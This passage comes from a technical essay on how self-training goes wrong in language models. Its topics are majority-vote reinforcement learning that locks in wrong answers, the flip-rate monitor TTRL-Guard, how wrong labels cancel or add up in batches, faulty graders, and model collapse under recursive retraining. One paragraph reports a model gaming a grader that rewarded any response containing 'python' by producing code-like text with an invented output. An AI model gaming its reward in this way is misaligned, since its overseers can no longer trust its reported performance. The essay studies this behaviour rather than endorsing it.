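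An experiment by He and colleagues is evidence against this. They trained the model on random subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems, with 32 problems per update and 600 updates in every run. Runs on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable. Runs on 512 or more broke down, with agreement rising and correctness falling. The researchers repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. The 512-problem runs broke down every time, and the 32-problem runs never did.

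Every run therefore had the same amount of training, spread over a different number of problems. The model saw each problem 600 times with the smallest subset, about 38 times with 512 problems, and only a little more than once with 16,384. Repetition did not cause the breakdown, and if anything protected against it.

He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model only locally, so that it memorizes a few answers and otherwise behaves as before. They point to the KL divergence from the original model, which reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. This evidence is weak because they measured the divergence on the training problems, so we can infer little from it about the model's behaviour on other problems, and because a factor of two is a small difference between a stable model and a broken one.

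When all of a model's samples agree on a problem, training on that problem no longer changes the model. If this is true of all 32 problems, the model has reached a fixed point, but only for training on those 32. If the same model is trained on 17,000 problems, its samples still disagree on most of them, so the updates continue and change the parameters that all problems share. The wrong answers to the first 32 may or may not survive these updates. Training stops changing the model only when its samples agree on every problem, and one way this can happen is that the model gives the same answer to all of them.

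One of the checks on the theorem shows that settled answers and a damaged model can go together. He and colleagues sampled 8 solutions to each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority rewards once and froze them, and then made 1,024 updates without sampling again. Agreement reached 100%, just as the formula predicts for the training problems. Accuracy on three separate competitions dropped to zero. The formula covers only the problems that supply the rewards, and in this case the cost fell on all the others. (Training so long on old samples is an extreme procedure, and it may have done much of the damage by itself.)

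Whether a model stays in the wrong state depends on what it trains on. As far as anyone has tested, it stays there when a small set of questions keeps returning, but with a large and varied supply it often goes on to degenerate collapse. The time a model spends in the wrong state before collapse varies greatly between models. On the 17,000 problems, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B had stopped matching the true rewards by step 40, and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B had nearly stopped matching by step 200. For a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned from another model's worked reasoning, more than 80% of the rewards were still correct at the end of the run.

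However, these counts don't distinguish between the two failures. He and colleagues date a model's collapse to the step at which fewer than 1% of its rewards match the true ones. The model with 32 wrong majorities would probably have met this criterion too, although it kept giving varied answers. The evidence that large runs end in degenerate collapse in the strict sense comes mainly from groups that read the outputs, such as Shafayat and colleagues, whose model always answered "1".

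Small test sets, for which the method was designed, belong to the first case. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 competition, once with majority votes and once with the correct answers. Agreement rose much faster with votes and soon reached its maximum. Accuracy with votes levelled off at about step 125 but did not crash. In their main comparison, accuracy on these problems rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with votes, compared with 62.7% with correct answers.

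Part of that 62.7% must be memorization, because the model trained on the same answers it was tested on. But the gap is still hard to reconcile with the claim in *TTRL* that training on voted answers closely matches training on correct ones. The size of the gap depends on the questions, and on the easier MATH-500 the same comparison gave 80.4% and 90.8%. Since average accuracy is 22% on problems where the samples nearly always agree, most of the answers the model settled on are wrong.

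### How correct answers disappear

The theorem doesn't cover questions on which the leading answer changes. Lin, Kuai and colleagues tracked such changes on each question in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four sets of mathematics questions, with 64 samples per vote and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

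Their main measure is the *flip rate*, the fraction of questions whose majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It can be used to monitor training without labels. In a typical run, the flip rate rises early, while several answers compete, and then falls as each question settles on one answer.

Lin and colleagues tracked correct answers on the questions where a model had got worse by the end of training or had been wrong throughout. When Llama trained on MATH-500, the correct answer at first won about 58% of the votes on these questions. By the last third of training, it won almost none. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *Correct-Answer Extinction Window*. It lasted about the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended sooner on the harder AIME questions.

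Some of this decline follows from selecting questions that ended badly, since any that started well must show a fall. But the selection doesn't explain why the correct answer went almost to zero, or why, as Lin and colleagues found, questions that had once got worse rarely recovered.

The odds calculation shows why recovery is so rare. Once the correct answer's probability falls to 0.016, it appears about once in a vote of 64, while the wrong answer appears about 62 times. Lin and colleagues place the point of no return much earlier, where the wrong answer passes half the samples, but that seems too early. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.51 and the correct one 0.45, the correct one still wins more than a quarter of votes with 64 samples. The wrong answer's lead becomes secure gradually, as the gap between the two grows.

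### Rising accuracy with degraded questions

For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues classed 53.8% of the questions as degraded by the end of training and only 0.2% as learned. Yet the model's accuracy on the same questions, averaged over single samples, rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. They take this to mean that average accuracy hides widespread damage.

A question counts as "degraded" if the fraction of correct samples is at least 0.5 over the first three checkpoints and more than 0.2 lower over the last five. This is broader than "went from right to wrong", which is how the paper describes it. A fall from 0.95 to 0.74 qualifies, even though the model still answers correctly about three times in four.

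If most of the falls were that small, the two results would be compatible, because the definitions alone allow a final average of up to about 68%, which is above 52.1%. But the average changes that Lin and colleagues report for each category show that the falls were large. The last column of the table gives the highest final average that each category's definition and average change allow.

| Category | Fraction of correct samples | Share of questions | Average change | Highest possible final average |
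|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | Starts at 0.5 or more, falls by more than 0.2 | 53.8% | −0.63 | 0.37 |
| Marginal degraded | Starts between 0.15 and 0.7, falls by more than 0.15 | 6.4% | −0.31 | 0.39 |
| Marginal stable | Starts between 0.15 and 0.7, doesn't fall by more than 0.15 | 0.4% | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| Stable always right | Starts at 0.7 or more, ends at 0.6 or more | 2.8% | −0.04 | 0.96 |
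| Learned | Starts below 0.15, ends at 0.5 or more | 0.2% | +0.76 | 0.91 |
| Always wrong | Starts below 0.15, ends below 0.5 | 36.4% | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Weighting the last column by the shares gives at most 31% correct for the whole set. This contradicts the figure of 52.1% for the same samples, so the broad definition does not reconcile the two results.

Both can still be true if they describe different samples. The accuracy of 52.1% comes from periodic tests with four responses per question, while the categories are based on label accuracy during training. The test result might come from an earlier and better checkpoint than the last five, or the two measurements might differ in how they sample solutions or extract answers. The second possibility would help explain the similar gap for Qwen2.5-7B, the other model with a full set of figures. The same calculation allows it at most 72%, but its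 reported accuracy is 81.0%. Until someone explains the difference, 53.8% is a doubtful measure of how much the reported accuracy hides.

The criteria also make it easier for a question to count as degraded than as learned. A degraded question needs to fall by only just over 0.2, while a learned one has to start below 0.15 and rise by at least 0.35. A question that goes from 0.2 to 0.9 therefore counts as "marginal stable". Gains before the first few checkpoints don't count either, because those checkpoints define the starting level. For example, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, but only 0.4% of the questions counted as learned.

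The narrower finding that remains doesn't depend on the disputed average. On many questions that Llama could answer at first, the correct answer lost its lead and nearly vanished from the samples. Fewer questions degraded in the stronger models, only 13.8% of MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The damage was also milder where Llama rarely answered correctly to begin with, since questions that it never answered correctly can't degrade. The damage is worst between these extremes, when a model finds the right answer fairly often but makes a plausible mistake about as often.

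### Intervening before the lead is settled

If correct answers disappear while the flip rate is high, that is the time to act. Lin and colleagues built a modified training loop, TTRL-Guard, that monitors each question's recent flip rate and changes the updates in three ways:

- While the majority answer keeps changing, the loop reduces the reward, so that a possibly wrong vote does less harm.
- During the same period, it gives a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the samples.
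- Once a formerly contested question has a steady leader with more than half the samples, the loop skips most further updates on it.

None of this requires knowing the correct answers. Like an exploration bonus, the second change preserves alternatives without any information about which is right.

For Llama on MATH-500, the two degraded categories shrank from a combined 60.2% of questions to 28.0%. The share that stayed reliably right grew from 2.8% to 32.0%, and accuracy rose from 52.1% to 57.3%. A rival method that weights votes by the model's confidence reached 61.7%. For the other two models, gains averaged 3.2 and 2.1 percentage points across the four question sets. The most publicized improvement, a 54% relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, is a rise from 15.6% to 24.1% on 30 questions, equivalent to two or three more correct answers.

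Weakening the early updates preserved more correct answers, which supports the idea that those updates decide much of the outcome. The results also show a falling flip rate, measured without labels, when a question settles, and the rate falls in the same way whether the winning answer is right or wrong. The third change therefore stops training on contested questions just as readily when they have settled on the correct answer.

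TTRL-Guard did little for questions the model got wrong from the beginning, whose share fell only from 36.4% to 35.2% for Llama on MATH-500. When a wrong answer leads from the first vote and no other answer comes close, as on most of the 32 problems He and colleagues selected, there may be hardly any flips to detect. The loop does slightly reduce the reward on questions whose leading answer has never been challenged, but these also include the questions the model has always answered correctly.

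## When wrong labels cancel out and when they add up

Majority-vote training often improves a model's answers to questions it was not trained on, even though it rewards whatever answer the model already gives most often, right or wrong. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base this way and tested it on 134 hard mathematics problems, almost all of them absent from the training set. Before training, the model's most frequent answer was wrong on 66 of these problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of the 66, or about 20%, whereas resampling without training turns a wrong majority into a right one only about 7% of the time. Of the other 68 problems, only 3 went from right to wrong.

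The convergence theorem of He and colleagues can't explain this improvement, because it models each question separately. The improvement must have come from training on other questions.

### One update for many questions

A language model uses the same parameters for every question. At each training step it answers a batch of B questions. The rewards on question i produce a gradient gᵢ, and the step moves the parameters in the direction of the sum G = g₁ + … + g_B.

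In a large batch, a question has very little influence on its own answer. Wilson and colleagues found that with 64 or 128 questions in the batch, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 0.4% of the change in the Qwen3 models' output on that question. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 64 questions, the figure was 0.8%. (With only 16 questions, it was 26% for Llama.)

A wrong label therefore does little damage to the model's accuracy on that question. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote picked a wrong answer on 76 questions that had at least one correct sample. The researchers estimate that the update from the whole batch still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of these questions.

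The errors from many wrong labels add up when they push the parameters in a common direction. These are called *coherent errors*. Suppose the classifier from the first section labels every husky in the snow "wolf". Each of those labels pushes it further towards treating snow as a sign of wolves. If it instead mislabels one husky because of a blurred muzzle and another because of a hidden ear, the two errors push in unrelated directions, and errors like these largely cancel in a big batch.

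### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues compare the update from majority votes with the one that the true labels would have produced from the same samples. They split the vote update into two parts,

G_vote = (1 − β) · G_true + E,

where E is at right angles to G_true. *Shrinkage*, β, is the fraction of the true-label update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. *Misdirection* is the part that points elsewhere, and its relative size is R = ‖E‖ / ‖G_true‖.

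Whether misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. For B vectors with root-mean-square length s,

‖v₁ + … + v_B‖² = B · s² · (1 + (B − 1)ρ),

where ρ is their average alignment, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The length of the sum grows like √B when ρ is zero. When ρ is positive, it eventually grows like B.

Applying this formula to the errors and to the true-label gradients, and dividing one by the other, gives the central proposition:

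R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

- ε is the fraction of questions whose majority answer is wrong.
- s_e is the typical length of the misdirecting part of one question's error, and s_g the typical length of one question's true-label gradient.
- ρ_e is the average alignment of the errors across questions, and ρ_g that of the true-label gradients.

If ρ_e is zero, R falls towards zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If ρ_e is positive, R can't fall below about ε · (s_e/s_g) · √(ρ_e/ρ_g), however large the batch. The table gives values for a case in which 30% of the majority answers are wrong, errors and gradients have the same typical length, and ρ_g is 0.02.

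| Questions in the batch | R if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | R if errors are as aligned as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.30 |

In a small batch, unrelated errors and errors that add up do almost the same harm, because unrelated errors cancel only when there are enough questions.

In the simplest case, errors are purely random, and each true reward r flips between 0 and 1 with probability ε. Its expected value becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε. Subtracting the question's average reward removes the constant ε, so the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the true one. With 20% of the rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as long and points in the same direction.

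### Measurements on five models

Even two updates computed from true labels aren't parallel if they come from different questions, because much of each gradient is specific to its question. Wilson and colleagues therefore split the questions into halves and measured three cosines between updates from different halves: between two true-label updates (Y), between two vote updates (Z), and between a vote update and a true-label update (X). The ratio X/√(YZ) estimates what X would be with unlimited questions. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

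| Model, before training | Two true-label updates (Y) | Vote and true-label update (X) | Noise-corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

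On all five models, the vote update agreed with the true-label update about as well as true-label updates agreed with each other. The estimate is most precise for the smallest Qwen model. For the Llama models, the intervals don't rule out an angle of 20 degrees or more between the vote and true-label updates.

The vote errors looked unrelated to one another. On Qwen3-4B-Base, their alignment was 0.0004 or less, about what a random reward produced. The true-label gradients had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.0066 on questions with a wrong one. The researchers estimated that the shared part of the true-label signal exceeds the question-specific part at roughly 40 to 50 questions, and they trained with 256 per step.

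The main comparison covers only the 164 of 256 questions that Qwen3-4B-Base answered correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. It omits questions the model never answered correctly, where a deep misconception is most likely. Wilson and colleagues repeated the comparison with all 256 questions. Misdirection rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true-label update, but the additional errors didn't measurably change the direction of the expected update. The noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985, with an interval from 0.940 to 1.073.

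Some of the agreement may reflect formatting more than mathematics. At the first step, the program could not extract an answer from a third of the responses. Such responses get zero reward under both votes and true labels, so both would train the model to finish with a readable answer. A "random vote", which picks one sampled answer at random and rewards every response that shares it, also reached a cosine of 0.961 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so a high cosine is easier to reach than it may seem.

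### The same error rate with different results

The most direct test of the account changes the pattern of errors while keeping the error rate fixed. Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for the same set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base responses in two ways. In one, they flipped rewards at random. In the other, they marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right, so the faulty rewards favoured short responses on every question.

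| Rewards flipped | Cosine with the true-label update, random flips | Cosine, flips by the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

At 31%, the update from the shared rule points slightly away from the true update. The random-flip figure in that row is rough because the two halves agreed too poorly for the researchers to give an interval. They found the same contrast on the other models.

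However, alignment alone doesn't determine how far an update turns. A learned reward model had slightly more aligned errors than the length rule, yet its update had a cosine of 0.982 with the true-label update. The floor in the proposition also depends on the size of the errors relative to the signal, which may explain why the reward model's update turned so little.

With majority voting, rewards are also wrong less often than labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that at the start of training in *TTRL*, only 37% of majority answers were correct, but 92% of rewards were. When the majority answer is wrong, most wrong answers still differ from it and correctly receive zero reward.

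### What this means for wrong fixed points

If the coherence account is right, a model that trains on many varied questions is unlikely to settle into unrelated mistakes. Each mistake has too little weight in the batch to persist, while skills that help with many questions keep growing. But when a misconception affects many questions in the same way, they all reinforce it. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail in such cases, but they tested this with an artificial length rule, not a real misconception.

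Even when wrong labels cancel out, the model can keep its wrong answers. Of the 66 test problems with a wrong majority answer, 53 still had one after 20 steps. In the run trained on majority votes, the average vote reward on the training questions exceeded accuracy by 0.09 at the start and by 0.15 later. In a run trained on true labels, the gap stayed at 0.09 to 0.10. The model trained on votes was giving some wrong answers more consistently, even as it improved overall.

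This account is compatible with the 32 wrong majority answers that He and colleagues trained into a model. Their batch of 32 questions was smaller than the 40 to 50 at which the shared signal starts to dominate in Qwen3-4B-Base, but the same questions returned at every step. An error that other errors cancel within one batch can still accumulate if the same question pushes the model in the same direction hundreds of times. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues name repeated questions as a likely cause of failure.

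Labeling errors can be systematic without anyone intending it. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of 400,000 labels for scanned documents, traces many wrong labels to category boundaries that nobody had specified. The errors go in the same direction throughout the collection, so a model trained on the labels learns the mistaken convention and applies it with high confidence. These labels came from outside the model, but a model that had learned the convention would reproduce it in its own pseudo-labels.

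### From one update to a whole run

Wilson and colleagues compare single updates, and similar updates don't guarantee that two training runs have the same result. They trained only one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps, with two runs per type of reward. On all 500 problems of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% after 20 steps with votes and to 84.5% with true labels. The gains in single-sample accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with true labels, so voting mostly made the model give its preferred answer more reliably.

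In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch to 512 questions didn't close the gap. A larger batch should have reduced the leftover noise within each batch, so this is evidence against that noise as the cause. The cause must instead be something that builds up across steps.

To look for such a build-up, the researchers compared the errors at steps 3 to 11. Errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for true-label gradients. The length of the accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594. A random walk built from the same errors gave a power of 0.540, and the true-label signal gave 0.762.

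The errors therefore accumulate slightly faster than they would by chance, but more slowly than the signal. Nine steps are too few to tell what would happen over a longer run. If the alignment stayed at 0.030, the shared part of the error would overtake the random part after about 34 steps, based on the formula for adding vectors, and the run ended before then. The runs that broke down in other experiments lasted hundreds of steps.

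The measurements during training are also sparse. At step 20, the vote update delivered 98% of the true-label update and pointed about 14 degrees away from it on the same batch. At step 10, even true-label updates agreed so poorly with one another that the researchers couldn't calculate a noise-corrected cosine. They have no explanation for this.

They also found that labels have to come from the current model. At step 20, the original model's majority answers were right on 33% of questions, close to the trained model's 35%, but the original model's labels produced only 63% of the true-label update. This is shrinkage, since misdirection was only slightly higher.

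### Training with faulty graders

Other groups have apparently not yet repeated the gradient measurements, but an earlier experiment tested a similar idea over much longer runs. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic for 500 steps, using a grader with deliberate faults. Random errors mostly delayed learning, with little effect on the final result. When the grader accepted every response containing the word "python", OLMo learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

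A third type of fault shows why the error rate is a poor guide. The grader accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and both models levelled off below their normal accuracy. When the grader accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct value, the range of accepted errors halved, but the results got worse, especially for OLMo. This was presumably because the false rewards now all pushed the model's estimates in the same direction.

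Still, a consistent fault isn't always harmful. When the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. The fault consistently pushed the model toward Chinese, which didn't conflict with the task. These graders also differ from majority votes because they contain true labels as well as faults, and because a model can learn to trigger a fault increasingly often.

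Experiments that use a model's own mistakes as labels are closer to majority voting, and their results are mixed. In a survey of 58 studies of imperfect rewards, Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhu and Kang that replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers from the model itself. Replacing 10% of them lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and replacing all of them lowered scores by 9.8. Entirely wrong labels did strikingly little damage, but the loss rose steadily with the error rate, and shrinkage may account for only part of it.

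Random errors aren't always harmless either. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards flipped on only 30%. The expected update would still have been in the right direction in both cases, so the outcome must depend on more than its direction.

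Ordinary supervised training shows the same contrast on a small scale. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), random errors in 3.5% of labels lower performance by about 0.1 percentage points, an estimate interpolated between test runs. When the same proportion of errors always confuse the same pairs of options, performance drops by about 1.3 points.

### Older theories of how self-training removes errors

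Researchers asked when self-training corrects its own labels well before anyone applied it to language-model reasoning. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, studied a classifier that fits fixed pseudo-labels and gives neighbouring images the same label. Two images are neighbours if slight alterations of each can produce the same picture.

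Their main assumption is *expansion*. A class has an expansion factor of c if every sufficiently small set of its images has neighbours that make up at least c times as much of the class. A few mislabelled images will then have many correctly labelled neighbours, and a classifier that must treat neighbours alike does better to overrule the few. The theorem requires an expansion factor above 3 and wrong pseudo-labels on less than a third of each class. The new error rate is then at most

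2/(c − 1) · (old error rate) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ,

where c is now the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the highest error rate in any class, and μ is the share of images that slight alterations can carry into another class. With c = 6 and μ = 0, an error rate of 10% falls to at most 4%.

Systematic errors can violate the expansion assumption even when they are fairly rare. Suppose a fifth of the wolf photographs show meadows and the classifier labels them all "husky". Slight alterations don't turn a meadow into snow, so their neighbours are mostly other photographs of wolves in meadows, with the same wrong label. For the theorem to apply, the neighbours would have to include more than three-fifths of all wolf photographs. If the classifier mislabels most wolves, it also exceeds the limit of one third.

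Wei and colleagues also prove a version without pseudo-labels, which recovers the classes only up to a renaming. A classifier that calls every wolf "husky" and every husky "wolf" would satisfy that guarantee.

Joo and Klabjan (2024), in *Improving self-training under distribution shifts via anchored confidence with theoretical guarantees*, instead take votes over time, combining a model's more confident predictions from successive rounds of training. If these predictions are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent between rounds, the paper's bound puts the chance of a wrong vote after 100 rounds below 0.2%. A model with a systematic error makes the same mistake in every round, which violates the independence assumption, so combining 100 votes is no more accurate than using one.

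Yet self-training can remove a systematic error. In *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) analysed a linear classifier that had learned to use a *spurious feature*, which is correlated with the label in the training data but unrelated to it in the new data. In their experiments with handwritten digits, the useful feature was the digit's shape and the spurious one was its colour.

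Entropy minimization can reduce or increase the weight a classifier puts on colour. The sign of the classifier's score t gives the class, and the size of t gives the confidence. Chen and colleagues approximate the entropy by exp(−|t|). If shape contributes 2 to the score and colour randomly adds or subtracts 1, the average loss is about 0.21 with colour and 0.14 without it, so training reduces the weight on colour. If shape contributes nothing, the loss is 0.37 with colour and 1 without it, so training increases the weight.

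The weight on the spurious feature provably shrinks towards zero if the starting classifier is accurate enough on the new data and doesn't rely too heavily on that feature. The proof also requires the useful features to form well-separated groups without large gaps in confidence. Otherwise, the images the classifier is already certain about may have almost no effect on training, even if they are the majority, and a few uncertain images may increase the weight on the spurious feature.

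In experiments with a small neural network, whether self-training helped depended on the starting classifier. When colour matched the digit in 95% of the labelled training images, self-training on new images with unrelated colours raised accuracy from 82% to 91%. When colour matched in 97%, self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to the poorer starting classifier, which suggests that the two starting classifiers lay in different basins of attraction.

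The assumption about the new data matters just as much. In the digit experiments, colour was no longer related to the class, so relying on it made the classifier's scores less consistent. If the wolves in a new collection still stood mostly in snow, the snow would agree with the other evidence in most photographs, and the proof would give no reason to expect self-training to remove the classifier's reliance on it.

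## Language models retrained on their own text

In recursive retraining, one language model writes text, a second learns to imitate it, and the second model's text trains a third. No vote or reward selects preferred answers, so the loop doesn't necessarily favour the most common answer, but it can still lose information about the world at every step.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divide model collapse into two phases. In *early model collapse*, the model loses the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare words, facts and events. In *late model collapse*, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety. They name three sources of error: finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training. Finite sampling is the main one and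 can cause collapse on its own.

### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose each model learns from 1,000 statements from the previous model and reproduces their frequencies perfectly. A fact that makes up a share π of a model's statements is missing from the next n statements with probability (1 − π)ⁿ. For a fact that makes up one statement in a thousand, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is missing, no later model can learn it. If it survives, it may appear once or several times, and the next generation can still lose it. The chance that it is gone rises to about 63% after three generations and 84% after ten. A fact ten times as common almost always survives the first generation but has an 18% chance of disappearing within ten.

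Sampling error can raise or lower a fact's share, so the average share over many such chains stays the same. But once a fact's share falls to zero, it cannot recover. Shumailov and colleagues show that a chain like this must end with every statement identical, and that each statement's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. With 1,000 statements, reaching that point would take on the order of a thousand generations.

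The same arithmetic applies to competing answers to a question. In the earlier counting problem, the wrong answer, 36, started with probability 0.40 and the correct answer, 72, with 0.35, and majority voting drove the model to 36. With plain resampling, 36 would take over in 40% of chains, 72 in 35%, and some other wrong answer in the rest. If training on one question didn't affect the model's answers to others, chance would determine each answer independently, and the model would end up with a mixture of right and wrong answers without collapsing.

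Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, tested the sampling explanation on simple models that predict each word from the two before it. The first generation learned from 30,000 tokens of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later generation learned from text written by the one before it. After 12 generations, 20% of the rare words remained. A calculation from word frequencies alone, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the share of surviving rare words to within 3 percentage points at every generation.

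### From missing facts to broken text

For neural language models, researchers usually track *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among 34 tokens. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles and reached a perplexity of 34 on held-out articles. They trained each later generation on continuations produced by the previous one, and perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When every generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, perplexity rose only slightly.

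The later models produced more text to which the original model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Finite sampling can't be the only cause, because the researchers generated text by beam search, which looks for probable continuations instead of drawing them at random.

In *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024), Marchi, Soatto and colleagues analyse a similar bias. Many systems sample at a *temperature* T, which replaces each probability p by p^(1/T) and rescales. They prove that the model eventually degenerates at any temperature other than 1 unless enough outside data arrives at each step. Its output shrinks to a small set if T is below 1 and becomes uniform if T is above 1.

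Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 shifts the split to 64% and 36%. If each generation fits only the previous one's output, the split reaches 92% and 8% after five generations. A low temperature therefore favours the leading answer, as majority voting does.

### Fluent text with wrong facts

A model that had lost factual knowledge but still wrote well would be harder to detect than one that wrote nonsense. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of loss in Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-following model. Each generation continued 64-token passages from Wikipedia, and these continuations made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the next generation's training text. Over about 14 generations, they tested the models on 100 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects.

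They describe three stages. At first the answers stay accurate. Then accuracy falls, but the model still gives confident answers in the right format. Finally, accuracy approaches the 25% expected from guessing, and the output becomes incoherent. Each stage comes sooner with more generated text, and only the runs with 100% generated text reached the last stage.

One history question asked what motivated the Spanish in the Americas. The original model chose the correct answer, expanding Spanish territory, with a probability of 0.999. In the run with 50% generated text, the model had switched to "Escaping oppression at home" by generation 4, with a probability of 0.93, and still gave that answer at generation 12. With 100% generated text, the model was producing gibberish by generation 4.

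The wrong answer in the 50% run looks stable, but the study is too small and too inconsistent to be strong evidence. It tests one small model on 100 questions per subject, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while the reported decline on world religions was only 0.8 points per generation. The paper also gives average accuracies of 72%, 58% and 41% for three ways of wording the questions, but its plot of the same comparison goes no higher than 35%. In the history example, the original model answers correctly in two columns and wrongly in the third, although it should be the same untouched model in all three.

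The models also lost some fluency. A classifier's coherence scores for their free text fell at every proportion of generated text. The short answers were still well formed when longer passages had begun to get worse.

Other researchers nevertheless treat the result as established. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026) write in *SynthSentry* that fluency is the last quality to degrade, but generated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy in their own small fine-tuning test.

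### Falling entropy before rising perplexity

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, claims that a model's predictions may lose variety while its perplexity on real text stays level or improves. Zhang measured variety as the average entropy of the predictions on a fixed set of prompts. In five runs of a small model trained on simple children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of generation 4. Perplexity passed five times its best value, Zhang's criterion for visible breakdown, at a median of generation 6.

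Zhang then repeated the experiment with GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on Wikipedia text.

| Generation | Entropy, no real text reserved | Perplexity | Entropy, 10% real text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 | 2.15 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 | 1.69 | 32.9 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 | 1.71 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 | 1.79 | 33.8 |
| 7 | 0.87 | 130.0 | 1.98 | 31.9 |
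| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 | 2.21 | 29.7 |

For two generations, the first run does what Zhang describes, with perplexity improving and entropy falling. But entropy is a poor warning sign here. In the first run, it fell below 1.74, half the starting value, at generation 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its best value. In the run with 10% real text, it fell below 1.74 at generation 2, and the run then recovered.

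The results of the children's-story experiment are also hard to interpret. The models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which lowers entropy even without retraining. The share of generated text rose in steps and reached 100% only at generation 4, so the real text remaining in the training data may explain why perplexity did not worsen before then.

Zhang also reports that models become harder to repair before the damage is visible, but the one run tested doesn't show this. Brief retraining with 0.5% real text brought the generation 2 model to a perplexity of 63.9 and the generation 4 model to 57.3. Retraining did clearly worse only from generation 6, around the time of the visible breakdown. The reported quartiles also don't fit the claim that entropy fell before the breakdown in all five runs. The quartiles imply that entropy dropped at generation 6 or later in at least one run, and that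 too few runs broke down late enough for the drop to have come first in every run.

### Wrong fixed points or early views of collapse

A wrong fixed point is stable only if it lasts. In both experiments, the models trained only on generated text kept getting worse, so their confident, fluent errors seem to be an early stage of a slow breakdown. Keisha and colleagues' runs with some real text are less clear. One wrong answer lasted for at least eight generations, but the free-form text was still deteriorating, and nobody ran the loop longer or tried to push the model back to the right answer.

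A chain that receives some real text in every generation can come to rest, though. In Le's model, φ is the chance that fresh text supplies a given fact, and σ is the chance that copying preserves it. The share of facts that a chain of models knows then changes from one generation to the next as

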